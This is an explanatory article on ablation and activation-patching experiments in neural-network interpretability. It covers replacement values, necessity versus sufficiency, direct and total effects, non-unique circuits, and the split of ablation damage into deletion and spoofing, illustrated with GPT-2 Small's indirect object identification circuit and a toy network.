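# What ablation experiments can and cannot show about the parts of a neural network

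## What does an ablation experiment measure?

An ablation experiment disables one part of a neural network and measures how the network's performance changes. It is a basic tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of which computations inside a trained network produce its behaviour. Researchers call any part they can disable on its own a component, or module. It may be a single neuron, an attention head or a whole layer. If performance drops sharply, researchers often conclude that the component does something necessary for the task. Most recent ablation experiments use transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models.

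### From brain lesions to neural networks

The method comes from neuroscience, where researchers damage tissue in a controlled way, or study patients with natural lesions, and see which abilities are impaired. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (Meyes, Lu and colleagues, 2019) cites experiments on cats in which researchers removed the subplate neurons of the visual cortex and found that these cells play a part in the development of ocular dominance, the tendency of cortical cells to respond more to one eye than the other.

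By the 1980s researchers were doing the same to artificial networks. *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, by Millière and Buckner, describes early studies that disabled units at random and found that performance declined gradually, a property that came to be called graceful degradation. Later studies targeted particular units. Meyes and colleagues trained a small network with 30 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, with an accuracy of 94.6%, and then removed the hidden units one at a time. Removing one unit lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, while removing another lowered it by 1.4. Removing a third lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but made the network better at recognising the digit 5, so the change in overall accuracy did not fully describe the effect of the removal.

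The main alternative to intervening is to look for correlations. A researcher can train a separate classifier, called a probe, to recover some property of the input, such as whether a noun is plural, from the network's internal activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond, where a good enough instrument might decode the word from the ripples even though the pond doesn't represent the word in any meaningful sense.

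Transformers provide a second kind of correlational evidence in their attention weights. Plots of which words each attention head gives weight to often resemble grammatical relations. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe how research in 2019 undermined this evidence. One group of researchers found very different attention patterns that gave identical predictions. Another found that removing the most heavily weighted words often changed little. In the same year, Michel and colleagues removed the 144 heads of the language model BERT one at a time and found that most contributed very little to performance.

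Intervention is also far easier in a network than in a brain. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers know a network's complete causal structure, can read every variable at once and can repeat an intervention as often as they like. But the variables have no obvious meaning.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. Neither block overwrites the vector at a token's position. Each computes something from it and adds the result to it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Later papers usually cite Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical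 Framework for Transformer Circuits*, for this picture. If $z^l$ is the residual stream after layer $l$, and $a^l$ and $m^l$ are the outputs of that layer's attention and MLP blocks, then

$$z^l = z^{l-1} + a^l + m^l.$$

After the last layer, the model rescales the stream and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, which gives a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

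An attention block consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head computes a query vector and compares it with the key vectors at that position and every earlier one. Better matches get larger attention weights, and the weights add up to one. The head then uses these weights to average a third set of vectors, the values, and adds a transformed version of the average to the stream at the current position. When most of the weight falls on one token, researchers say the head attends to that token. Heads are the only components that move information from one position to another.

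An MLP block works on each position separately. Its hidden units are usually called the transformer's neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a non-linear function, and uses the result to scale a fixed vector, which it adds to the stream. Researchers disagree about whether single neurons are sensible units to ablate. Many neurons respond to several unrelated properties, so researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks activations down into more interpretable features. However, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as those features.

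### The indirect object identification task

The best-known case study is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). It studied GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The researchers gave the model unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). The prompts came from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects.

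Wang and colleagues scored an answer by subtracting the logit for "John" from the logit for "Mary". This logit margin averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts and was positive for 99.3% of them. Because the softmax is exponential, a margin of 3.56 on a single prompt makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

Their explanation takes the form of a circuit, a small set of components, with their connections, that they propose as the mechanism for the behaviour. It has 26 attention heads in seven classes, and its core follows three steps:

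1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and add a signal that this name has occurred before.
2. At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads (S for subject) pick up that signal and steer later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads, also at the end, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

The three name-mover heads are 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero. Evidence besides ablation also supports their label. On average, they put 0.59 of their attention on the right name. Wang and colleagues also calculated what each head would output if it attended perfectly to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

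### One ablation, step by step

To ablate head 9.9, a researcher first runs the intact model on a set of IOI prompts and records the average logit margin. The researcher then runs the same prompts again, but replaces the output of head 9.9 with another vector, one meant to carry no information about the current prompt. The other heads in layer 9 are unaffected because they work in parallel, and everything after them runs as usual on the altered residual stream. The model's weights stay the same. Finally, the researcher subtracts the old average margin from the new one.

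Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write this difference, the ablation effect, as

$$\Delta = P(\text{component ablated}) - P(\text{intact}),$$

where $P$ is the chosen measure of performance. If the margin fell from 3.56 to 3.00, the effect would be −0.56. Li and Janson measure performance by a loss, which rises when the model does worse, so in their results damage has a positive sign. Other authors subtract the other way round.

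The result depends on four choices: the component, the replacement value, the dataset and the metric.

The choice of component to ablate matters because the effect of ablating several parts together can differ from the sum of their separate effects. When Wang and colleagues ablated the MLP blocks of GPT-2 Small one at a time, the model still did well at indirect object identification (IOI) except when they ablated the first block. When they ablated all the later blocks together, the model could no longer do the task.

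The dataset and the metric can change a model's measured accuracy even before anything is ablated. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for GPT-2 Small on IOI, while Wang and colleagues report 99.3%. The model is the same, so the gap must come from the prompts or the scoring rule. For example, ranking "Mary" above "John" is easier than ranking "Mary" above every other token in the vocabulary.

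*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends the logit margin over probability and accuracy. A component that raises the logits of both names equally does not change the margin, so the metric excludes components that only favour names in general. Probability can misrepresent the size of an effect, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on its starting value. Accuracy misses any change too small to alter the top answer. The margin alone does not show whether it shrank because the logit for "Mary" fell or because the logit for "John" rose, so the separate logits are also needed.

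### What replaces the output

Four replacement values are in common use.

| Type of ablation | What replaces the component's output | What remains of the original output |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | Nothing |
| Mean | Its average over a dataset | Whatever is constant across the dataset |
| Resample | Its value on another, randomly drawn prompt | Whatever is constant across the dataset, now mixed with details of the other prompt |
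| Counterfactual | Its value on a matched prompt that differs only in the information under study | Whatever depends only on what the two prompts share |

A head's output consists of its average plus its variation around that average. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the variation. For a name-mover head, the variation includes which name the head is copying, and the average reflects that it is copying a name at all.

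There is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral output for a component. Later components may depend on its average output as a constant, and zeroing removes that constant along with the information. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results and used mean ablation instead.

They also had to decide which prompts to average over. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, and the task depends on that repetition, so an average over IOI prompts would have kept information about it. They instead averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to", which have no correct answer. They averaged separately for each template so that each position kept the same grammatical role.

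Counterfactual ablation goes furthest in this direction. For each prompt, it runs the model on such a sentence and replaces the component's original output with its output there. This requires a suitable matched prompt for every original, and many tasks have no obvious one. Li and Janson consider this only a partial ablation, because the matched prompt depends on the original and so the replacement still carries some information about it. The terminology also varies, with Heimersheim and Nanda using "resample ablation" for replacement from a matched prompt too.

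Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* that the choice of replacement value significantly affects which components appear influential, and some of the measured damage can come from the replacement value rather than from the missing information.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Counterfactual ablation is a form of activation patching, in which a researcher copies a component's activation from one run of the model into another and looks for a change in the output. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves the activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, replacing one activation with its saved counterpart. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries information about the landmark. This test does not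 detect components that deal only with what the prompts have in common, such as that both call for a place. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead identify components that carry information about the language.

Patching can copy activations in either direction between two runs, one on a clean prompt that produces the behaviour and one on a corrupted, or altered, version of that prompt. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising, tests whether the original activation was necessary to maintain the behaviour, which is all that ordinary ablation tests. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run, or denoising, tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

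Noising and denoising can give different results. Suppose component C produces the right answer only if it receives the right signal from both A and B. Noising A breaks the behaviour, so A is necessary, but denoising A alone restores nothing, because the signal from B is still wrong. Now suppose that either signal is enough. Noising A does nothing, because C still receives the right signal from B, while denoising A restores the behaviour completely. Ablating one component at a time in this second arrangement would identify C but miss both A and B.

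A component can also be sufficient to restore the behaviour without being the whole mechanism. Denoising C restores the behaviour in both arrangements, because C's clean activation already contains the results of everything A and B did.

Researchers can also test whether an entire circuit is sufficient by ablating everything outside it. The share of the full model's performance that remains measures the circuit's faithfulness. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the attention heads outside their 26-head circuit, the model kept 87% of its original logit margin. But they left all the MLP blocks intact, so the result shows that these heads suffice without the other attention heads when the rest of the network is in place.

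### Direct and total effects

A component's output can affect the model's output in two ways. It stays in the residual stream, where it contributes to the final logits, and it is also input to later components, whose outputs may change as a result. McGrath and colleagues define the direct effect as the change in the model's output when the component's value is replaced and every other component keeps its value from the intact run. The total effect, which an ordinary ablation measures, is the change when all later components are also recomputed.

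The total and direct effects of an ablation can differ greatly. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, McGrath and colleagues found that ablating early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, because nearly all of their influence passed through later layers. For the very last layers, nearly all of the effect was direct, because few later layers remained to respond. A large ablation effect therefore does not show that a component itself produces the answer.

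Researchers who study causal mediation use different terms for the same measurement. Mueller and colleagues treat the input as the cause and the component as a mediator between input and output, so they call the change from replacing the component's value its indirect effect. McGrath and colleagues call the same quantity, with the opposite sign, the total effect.

Wang and colleagues found the name-mover heads by measuring direct effects with path patching, which replaces one head's output with its value on a three-name sentence and holds every other head at its original value. Later MLP blocks may still change, so this definition of "direct" is slightly looser than that of McGrath and colleagues. Patching head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 greatly reduced the logit margin, while patching head 10.7 or 11.10 raised it. Wang and colleagues then ablated all three name-mover heads at once and let activations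 in the rest of the network change. The margin fell by only 5%, or about 0.18, because other heads made up for most of the loss.

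## Which different roles can produce the same loss of performance?

If ablating a component makes a model worse at a task, the component may have computed the answer, passed on an answer that another component computed, or supplied a constant that other components need. A toy network small enough to check by hand shows that an ablation can give the same result in all three cases.

### Four wirings with the same ablation effect

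The network receives an input $x$, which is +1 or −1 equally often, and produces an output $y$. It answers correctly when $y$ has the same sign as $x$. When $y$ is zero it has to guess, and half of its guesses are right. A researcher wants to know what one component, $m$, does. Another component, $u$, always equals $x$. The network also performs a second, unrelated task, on which guessing is again right half the time. Consider four possible wirings:

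- In wiring A, $m$ computes $x$ directly from the input, and $y = 2m$. The output does not depend on $u$.
- In wiring B, $m$ copies $u$, and $y = 2m$.
- In wiring C, $m$ is always 1, and $y = 2mu$. Here $u$ carries the answer and $m$ only scales it.
- Wiring D is the same as C, except that $m$ also multiplies the output of the second task.

In the intact network, $y = 2x$ in all four wirings, so accuracy is 100%. Setting $m$ to zero makes $y$ zero in all four, so accuracy drops to 50%. A more sensitive metric would not help distinguish the wirings, because any measure calculated from $y$ changes by the same amount in each.

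Three more experiments are enough to tell the wirings apart. The table gives the accuracy after each one.

| Experiment | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set $m$ to zero, test the first task | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Replace $m$ with its mean, test the first task | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Set $u$ to zero, test the first task | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Set $m$ to zero, test the second task | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

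In A and B, $m$ is +1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half, so its mean is zero and mean ablation does the same damage as zero ablation. In C and D, $m$ is always 1, so mean ablation changes nothing. Setting $u$ to zero then separates A from B, because the answer passes through $u$ on its way to the output in B but not in A. The second task separates C from D.

The researcher needs all three of these extra experiments. Without mean ablation, B and C would give the same results. Without the ablation of $u$, A and B would, and without the second task, C and D would.

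Even the full table can only distinguish between the wirings on the list. Suppose $m$ is always 1, as in wiring C, but acts as a switch, so that $y = 2u$ when $m$ is above 0.5 and $y = 0$ otherwise. This network gives the same four results as C. To tell them apart, the researcher would have to set $m$ to a value between 0 and 1, such as 0.25. Wiring C would then output $0.5u$ and still answer every question correctly, while the network with the switch would output 0 and its accuracy would fall to chance.

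Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) make the same point about real models in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. A deletion tests only one strength of intervention, so it cannot distinguish a component that switches on from one that responds in proportion. They varied the strength of an intervention in four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and measured how components in later layers responded. Straight lines fitted at three strengths predicted the response at two others with a typical error of 9% of the response's range. This suggests a proportional response, at least within the altered component's normal range of values.

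### A near-constant group of neurons in a language model

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found a group of neurons that resembles $m$ in wiring C. The model, Qwen3-0.6B, had to answer ten two-option questions about capital cities. Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons by the measured or estimated damage from zeroing them. Zeroing all 12 lowered the logit margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the same 12 neurons lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions.

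Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with the ones they had on other capital questions, and the margin barely changed. Replacing them with their average over other questions made no difference either. The activations were almost the same on every question, typically varying by 0.12 compared with a typical size of 2.53. Without these tests, a researcher might have concluded from the earlier result that the neurons help the model recall capitals. Comparing the group with random neurons could not have revealed that the activations were nearly constant, because that comparison shows only that the selected group matters more than most.

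This evidence makes it unlikely that the neurons carry the answer to any particular question, but it does not establish what the constant is for. The constant could scale another signal, as $m$ does in wiring C, or it could be an offset that later layers depend on. The study is also small, with one model, 20 questions and one random group per question.

### Ablation as a model with three variables

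Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) explain formally in *Causal Abstraction* why an ablation reveals so little about a component's role. In their framework, a causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that calculates its value from those of others. An intervention overrides one of these rules, for instance by fixing a variable at zero. A simple causal model accurately summarises a network if there is a translation between the two under which corresponding interventions always give corresponding results.

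To describe an ablation, the simple model needs only three variables: the input $X$, the output $Y$ and an on/off variable $Z$. $Z$ is 0 when the component has the value it would normally have on that input, and 1 when the ablation has changed that value. For the toy network, the rule for the output is

$$Y = \begin{cases} 2X & \text{if } Z = 0, \\ 0 & \text{if } Z = 1. \end{cases}$$

All four wirings fit this rule exactly, so zeroing $m$ cannot distinguish them. In the simple model, $X$ and $Z$ both affect $Y$, but $X$ does not affect $Z$, so the model has no variable for whatever information passes from the input through $m$. Geiger and colleagues conclude that ablation studies test whether a model uses a concept, but "do not characterize how that concept is used".

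The definition of $Z$ also explains the second row of the table. Replacing $m$ with its mean in wiring C leaves $m$ at its normal value, so $Z$ is still 0, which formally means that no ablation has taken place.

Activation patching corresponds to a different simple model, a chain in which $X$ affects $Z$ and $Z$ affects $Y$, where $Z$ is no longer an on/off variable and can hold information about the input. Patching $m$ from a run with $x = -1$ into a run with $x = +1$ changes $m$ from +1 to −1 in wirings A and B, which flips the output from 2 to −2. In C and D, $m$ is 1 in both runs, so the output stays the same. Patching $m$ therefore shows whether it carries $x$, but not whether it computed $x$ itself or copied it from $u$.

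*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026), which analyses ablations of a model's weights in an idealised network, distinguishes patching, which "moves a contrast", from ablation, which "removes a level". The level is a component's value on one input, and the contrast is the difference between its values on two inputs. In wiring C, $m$ has a level but no contrast. The two experiments measure different quantities, so a large ablation effect with no patching effect is neither a contradiction nor a sign of noisy measurement.

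### The size of an effect and its helpfulness

A loss of performance gives even less information than the change in the output, because it only measures how much better or worse the output became, averaged over many inputs. Ablating a component that helps on some inputs and hurts on others can change the output a lot but have little effect on average performance.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, measured these two things separately. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, trained a transformer with one layer and 2.9 million parameters. They then rewrote it as about 331 million "virtual weights", each of which gives the direct effect of one unit, such as a token or a feature, on another. For each weight they defined two quantities:

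- Effectiveness is the size of the weight's effect on the model's output probabilities, whether the effect is good or bad.
- Helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when they ablate the weight. It is negative if the model does better without the weight.

The model's loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to that token. Consider a weight that adds an amount $c$ to the logit of one candidate token, and let $p$ be the probability that the model gives this token. The weight's effectiveness at that position is approximately

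$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)\,c^2.$$

Removing the weight changes the loss by

$$\log\!\left(1 - p\,(1 - e^{-c})\right) + c \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{the candidate is the right token}],$$

where the last factor is 1 if the candidate is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose that $c = 1$ and $p = 0.2$. The effectiveness is 0.08 in either case. If the candidate is right, removing the weight raises the loss by 0.86, so the weight was helping. If the candidate is wrong, removing the weight lowers the loss by 0.14, so it was doing harm. With these values, the weight is helpful on average only if its candidate is right more than about 13.5% of the time.

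Some weights only make predictions worse. Turner and colleagues call these interference weights and give the example of the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", which the model has to finish with "E" after the token "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to the output favours "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight makes the prediction worse whenever it has an effect. Interference weights arise because the model has to pass information about thousands of tokens and features through a residual stream with only 256 dimensions, so it cannot set every connection independently. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) had already studied such weights in toy models in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*.

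The large weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN", because other parts of the model consistently overrode it. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the least effective ones had almost no effect on the loss, and the moderately effective ones were a mixture of helpful and harmful. The most effective weights were all helpful, and within each type of connection the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

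A moderate change in a model's output after ablation is therefore weak evidence that the ablated part is useful. A rise in loss is direct evidence that the part was useful on the data tested, but it could come from a large benefit on a few inputs or a small benefit on many. It is unclear how far the proportions apply to ordinary components of large models, because this model had only one layer and ablating a virtual weight does not remove any single part of the original network.

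### More than one circuit and more than one algorithm

In the toy example, the researcher had a list of four wirings and only needed to rule out three, but researchers who study a real network have no such list. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests would rule out all but one explanation. They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that passes a given set of tests. The term comes from statistics, where a model's parameters are identifiable if the data can determine them uniquely.

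They used networks so small that they could list the possible explanations and test them. Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then applied two common research strategies.

One strategy is to find a circuit first and interpret it afterwards. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they looked for ways to label every neuron with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched the neuron's activations. They found an average of 536 valid labellings per circuit.

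The other strategy is to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. The researchers took two algorithms for XOR and tried to match their intermediate steps to groups of neurons. To test a match, they replaced an intermediate value in the algorithm with its value from a run on a different input, made the same replacement in the corresponding neurons, and checked whether the algorithm and the network still gave the same answer. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which they agree. Both algorithms reached 100%, and together they matched the network in 159 different ways.

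So there was more than one possible circuit, and a given circuit had more than one possible interpretation. There was also more than one possible algorithm, and a given algorithm could be matched to more than one place in the network.

One of the circuits they list shows how this can happen. In its first layer, neuron P is on unless both inputs are 1, and neuron Q is on only if both inputs are 0. A neuron in the next layer is on exactly when P is on, but it is equally correct to say that it is on exactly when P or Q is on. The two descriptions disagree only when Q is on and P is off, which no input can produce. The toy network has a similar ambiguity. Because $u$ always equals $x$, we cannot tell from ordinary inputs which of them $m$ depends on.

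Larger networks had more valid explanations. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first strategy. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

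These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models could be different, but later studies have found similar results in pretrained language models. Chen, Jin and colleagues (*All Circuits Lead to Rome*, 2026) searched GPT-2 for sets of connections that could do the indirect object identification task with every other connection set to zero. After finding one set, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet both chose the right name every time. After 20 such searches, only 11 connections appeared in every set.

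Chen and colleagues distinguish this from backup components, which become important only after an ablation, because they believe both sets are active in the intact model. But the two sets are not independent copies. When they deleted the smaller set's connections from the full model, accuracy fell to 46%, even though about 93% of the larger set remained. The 96 shared connections may be vital, or the remaining connections may interfere with the task. In either case, a set of connections that can do a task alone may be unable to do it inside the damaged model.

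Yavuz examined the same issue in small groups of neurons. One test question asked who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. To answer "Scar", a model must first work out that the main character is Simba. Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question that asked only who the main character is. The model then answered "Simba". Yavuz repeated this with every possible subset of the 12 neurons, and with other two-step questions, in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Replacing the activations of the full group changed the model's preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, there were two subsets with no neurons in common, and replacing the activations of either one was enough to change the answer.

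Such alternatives were much more common when the model's original logit margin was small. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of the other 13. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the data, so the exact figures are tentative. The pattern is plausible, though, because many different small changes will alter a model's answer if it is already close to changing. Whether a group of neurons looks uniquely important therefore depends partly on how confident the model was.

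Different circuits can amount to the same explanation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that changing the statistics of the input while keeping the task the same led to circuits that differed in structure but were interchangeable in function, in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and also obtained different circuits, but these were not interchangeable. It matters little which circuit a researcher reports if the circuits always behave the same way, but if they don't, they lead to different predictions, and the researcher may be able to decide between them with a further experiment.

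The problem becomes extreme if researchers place no limits on how they match an algorithm to a network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak conditions, any network can then be matched perfectly to any algorithm. They also reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on indirect object identification with untrained language models whose weights were random. Allowing only linear matches avoids this, but the result then depends on the assumption that networks store information linearly.

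### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may still be useful without being unique, if it lets people predict or control what a network does. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Anyone who wants a unique explanation will need stricter tests. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, preferring the simplest circuit was not enough to single one out, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

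How much uniqueness matters depends on what people want to predict. If they only want to know what happens when $m$ is zero, the four wirings of the toy network are equally good explanations. If they want to disable the first task without affecting the second, they need to know whether the network has wiring C or D. If they want to reverse the network's answers, they don't need to know which wiring is correct, because changing the sign of $m$ works in all four.

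### Validation and identification

Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that "Validation is not identification", and that researchers should state the assumptions that connect their measurements to their conclusions. Validation measures, such as an ablation effect or a circuit's faithfulness, describe what happened when researchers intervened. Identification assumptions are the conditions under which that result would imply a particular mechanism.

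Suppose a researcher zeroes $m$ and concludes from the drop in accuracy that $m$ carries $x$. This inference is valid only if zeroing $m$ removes information about $x$ and nothing else that the network needs, which is true in wirings A and B but false in C and D. Mean ablation would test this assumption, but measuring the drop more precisely or on more inputs would not.

Lin and Liu list the assumptions behind several common methods. Activation patching assumes that the intervention does not activate a normally dormant pathway. Studies that ablate a representation to see whether the model uses it assume that the ablation removes all of it, which is false if the same information is present elsewhere.

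Lin and Liu examined ten well-known interpretability papers to find out how often researchers state such assumptions. None had a section devoted to identification assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Five used a validation measure to support a causal claim without separating the two, and three more partly did so. Two people then independently assessed 30 papers and again found no dedicated section. They judged that 19 to 26 of the papers substituted validation for identification, depending on how their disagreements were settled.

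The audit is weaker evidence than the figure of zero in 30 suggests. For these 30 papers, the assessors read only the abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, and an abstract would rarely reveal whether the paper has a section on assumptions. The evidence from full texts comes from the first ten papers, which only one person assessed. Lin and Liu also chose the papers deliberately rather than at random, and they say their figures do not estimate how common the problem is.

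The two assessors also often disagreed. They gave the same rating for whether a paper disclosed its assumptions 57% of the time. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.26, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Lin and Liu interpret the low score to mean that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but it could equally mean that the rating criteria were unclear.

Lin and Liu's argument does not depend on these counts. They want authors to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list its assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions were false. Econometrics has a similar convention, which has clarified disputes about causes but not ended them. Lin and Liu acknowledge that the practice could become a formality, and they recommend that reviewers look for real tests. For the toy network,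 a paper that met this standard would report the drop from 100% to 50%, state the assumption that zero is a neutral value for $m$, and report the result of mean ablation.

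## How much of the loss comes from the replacement value?

In wiring C of the toy network, $m$ carries no information about the input, so all the damage from zeroing it comes from the value the researcher put in. The same can happen in a real network, where nobody knows in advance which values are neutral.

### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson divide the damage from an ablation into two parts, deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information about the input that the component's original output carried. Spoofing is the harm the replacement does by giving later components false information. The replacement may make the model process the input as if it were a different one. It may also conflict with the outputs of other components, so that later components receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

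They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has only two possible inputs and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. The intact model gives the right label a probability of 1. If an ablation only deleted information, the model should give each label a probability of one half. The loss would then be log 2 (about 0.69) in KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the researcher inserts the component's value from the other input, the model gives the wrong label a probability of 1 and the loss is infinite. That value is normal for the component, so staying within the normal range does not prevent spoofing.

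A researcher who wants to know how much the model needs a component's information cares only about the effect of deletion. Zero, mean and resample ablation all choose the replacement value without regard to the current input, so they all delete everything the component could convey about that input and differ only in how much spoofing they add.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson therefore look for the replacement that does the least damage. Let $M(x)$ be the intact model's output on input $x$, and let $M_a(x)$ be its output when the component has the fixed value $a$. For a loss function $L$, the average loss is

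$$g(a) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[L(M_a(x),\, M(x))\big].$$

Optimal ablation replaces the component's output with the constant $a^*$ that minimizes the loss $g(a)$. This loss compares the ablated model's predictions with the intact model's, not with the right answers. The intact model therefore has zero loss, so $g(a)$ is the ablation effect.

No replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage on average. Suppose the researcher draws a replacement $A$ at random from any distribution. Because $A$ is independent of the input, learning that $A = a$ reveals nothing about which input the model has, and the expected loss is $g(a)$. The effect of the whole procedure is the average of these losses:

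$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_A[g(A)] \geq g(a^*),$$

since an average cannot be lower than the minimum. The proof covers zero, mean and resample ablation, but not counterfactual ablation, where the replacement depends on the input. Li and Janson attribute any damage beyond $g(a^*)$ to spoofing, because the optimal constant deletes just as much information.

Suppose the toy network's loss is squared error, and let $g(a)$ be the average loss when $m$ is replaced by the constant $a$. In wiring A, where $y = 2m$ and $m = x$, $g(a) = 4a^2 + 4$, which is smallest at $a = 0$. In wiring C, where $y = 2mu$ and $m = 1$, $g(a) = 4(a-1)^2$, which is smallest at $a = 1$. Zero ablation has an effect of 4 in both wirings, while optimal ablation has an effect of 4 in A and 0 in C. The damage from zero ablation is therefore all deletion in A and all spoofing in C.

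Mean ablation would give the same answers here. Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant if the loss is squared error and the later computation is linear in the component's output. In a non-linear network, the mean can be a bad choice. Suppose $m = x$ but the output is $y = 2um^2$. Since $m$ is always +1 or −1, $m^2$ is always 1 and the output is always $2u$. But the mean of $m$ is zero, a value that $m$ never takes, so mean ablation reduces the output to zero. Resample ablation does no damage, because it only uses values that $m$ takes, and optimal ablation does none either.

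There is no formula for $a^*$ in a real network, so Li and Janson started from the mean and improved it by gradient descent, the method developers use to train networks. They did this for each of the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks of GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification (IOI), and compared the results with those of other ablations.

| Type of ablation | Average effect (KL divergence) | Optimal effect as a share of this effect, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
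|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

By this accounting, for the median component, spoofing makes up about two-thirds of the effect of mean ablation and almost nine-tenths of the effect of zero ablation. The choice of method also changes which components look important. Optimal ablation ranks them similarly to counterfactual ablation, but zero ablation ranks them quite differently.

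For the median component, the optimal effect is close to the counterfactual effect, but on average it is only 12% as large. Nearly all of that difference must come from the half of the components where the two methods disagree most. So even a value taken from a carefully matched prompt can do much more damage than the best constant, although the constant deletes at least as much information.

### Activations outside the normal range

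Researchers often explain spoofing by saying that the replacement takes the network outside its normal range, or "out of distribution". This can happen even when every individual value is normal. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose the activations of two neurons, plotted against each other, always fall within a circle of radius $r$ around the origin. One input gives $(r, 0)$ and another gives $(0, r)$. If a researcher copies the first neuron's value from the first run into the second, the result is $(r, r)$, which is outside the circle because it is $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre.

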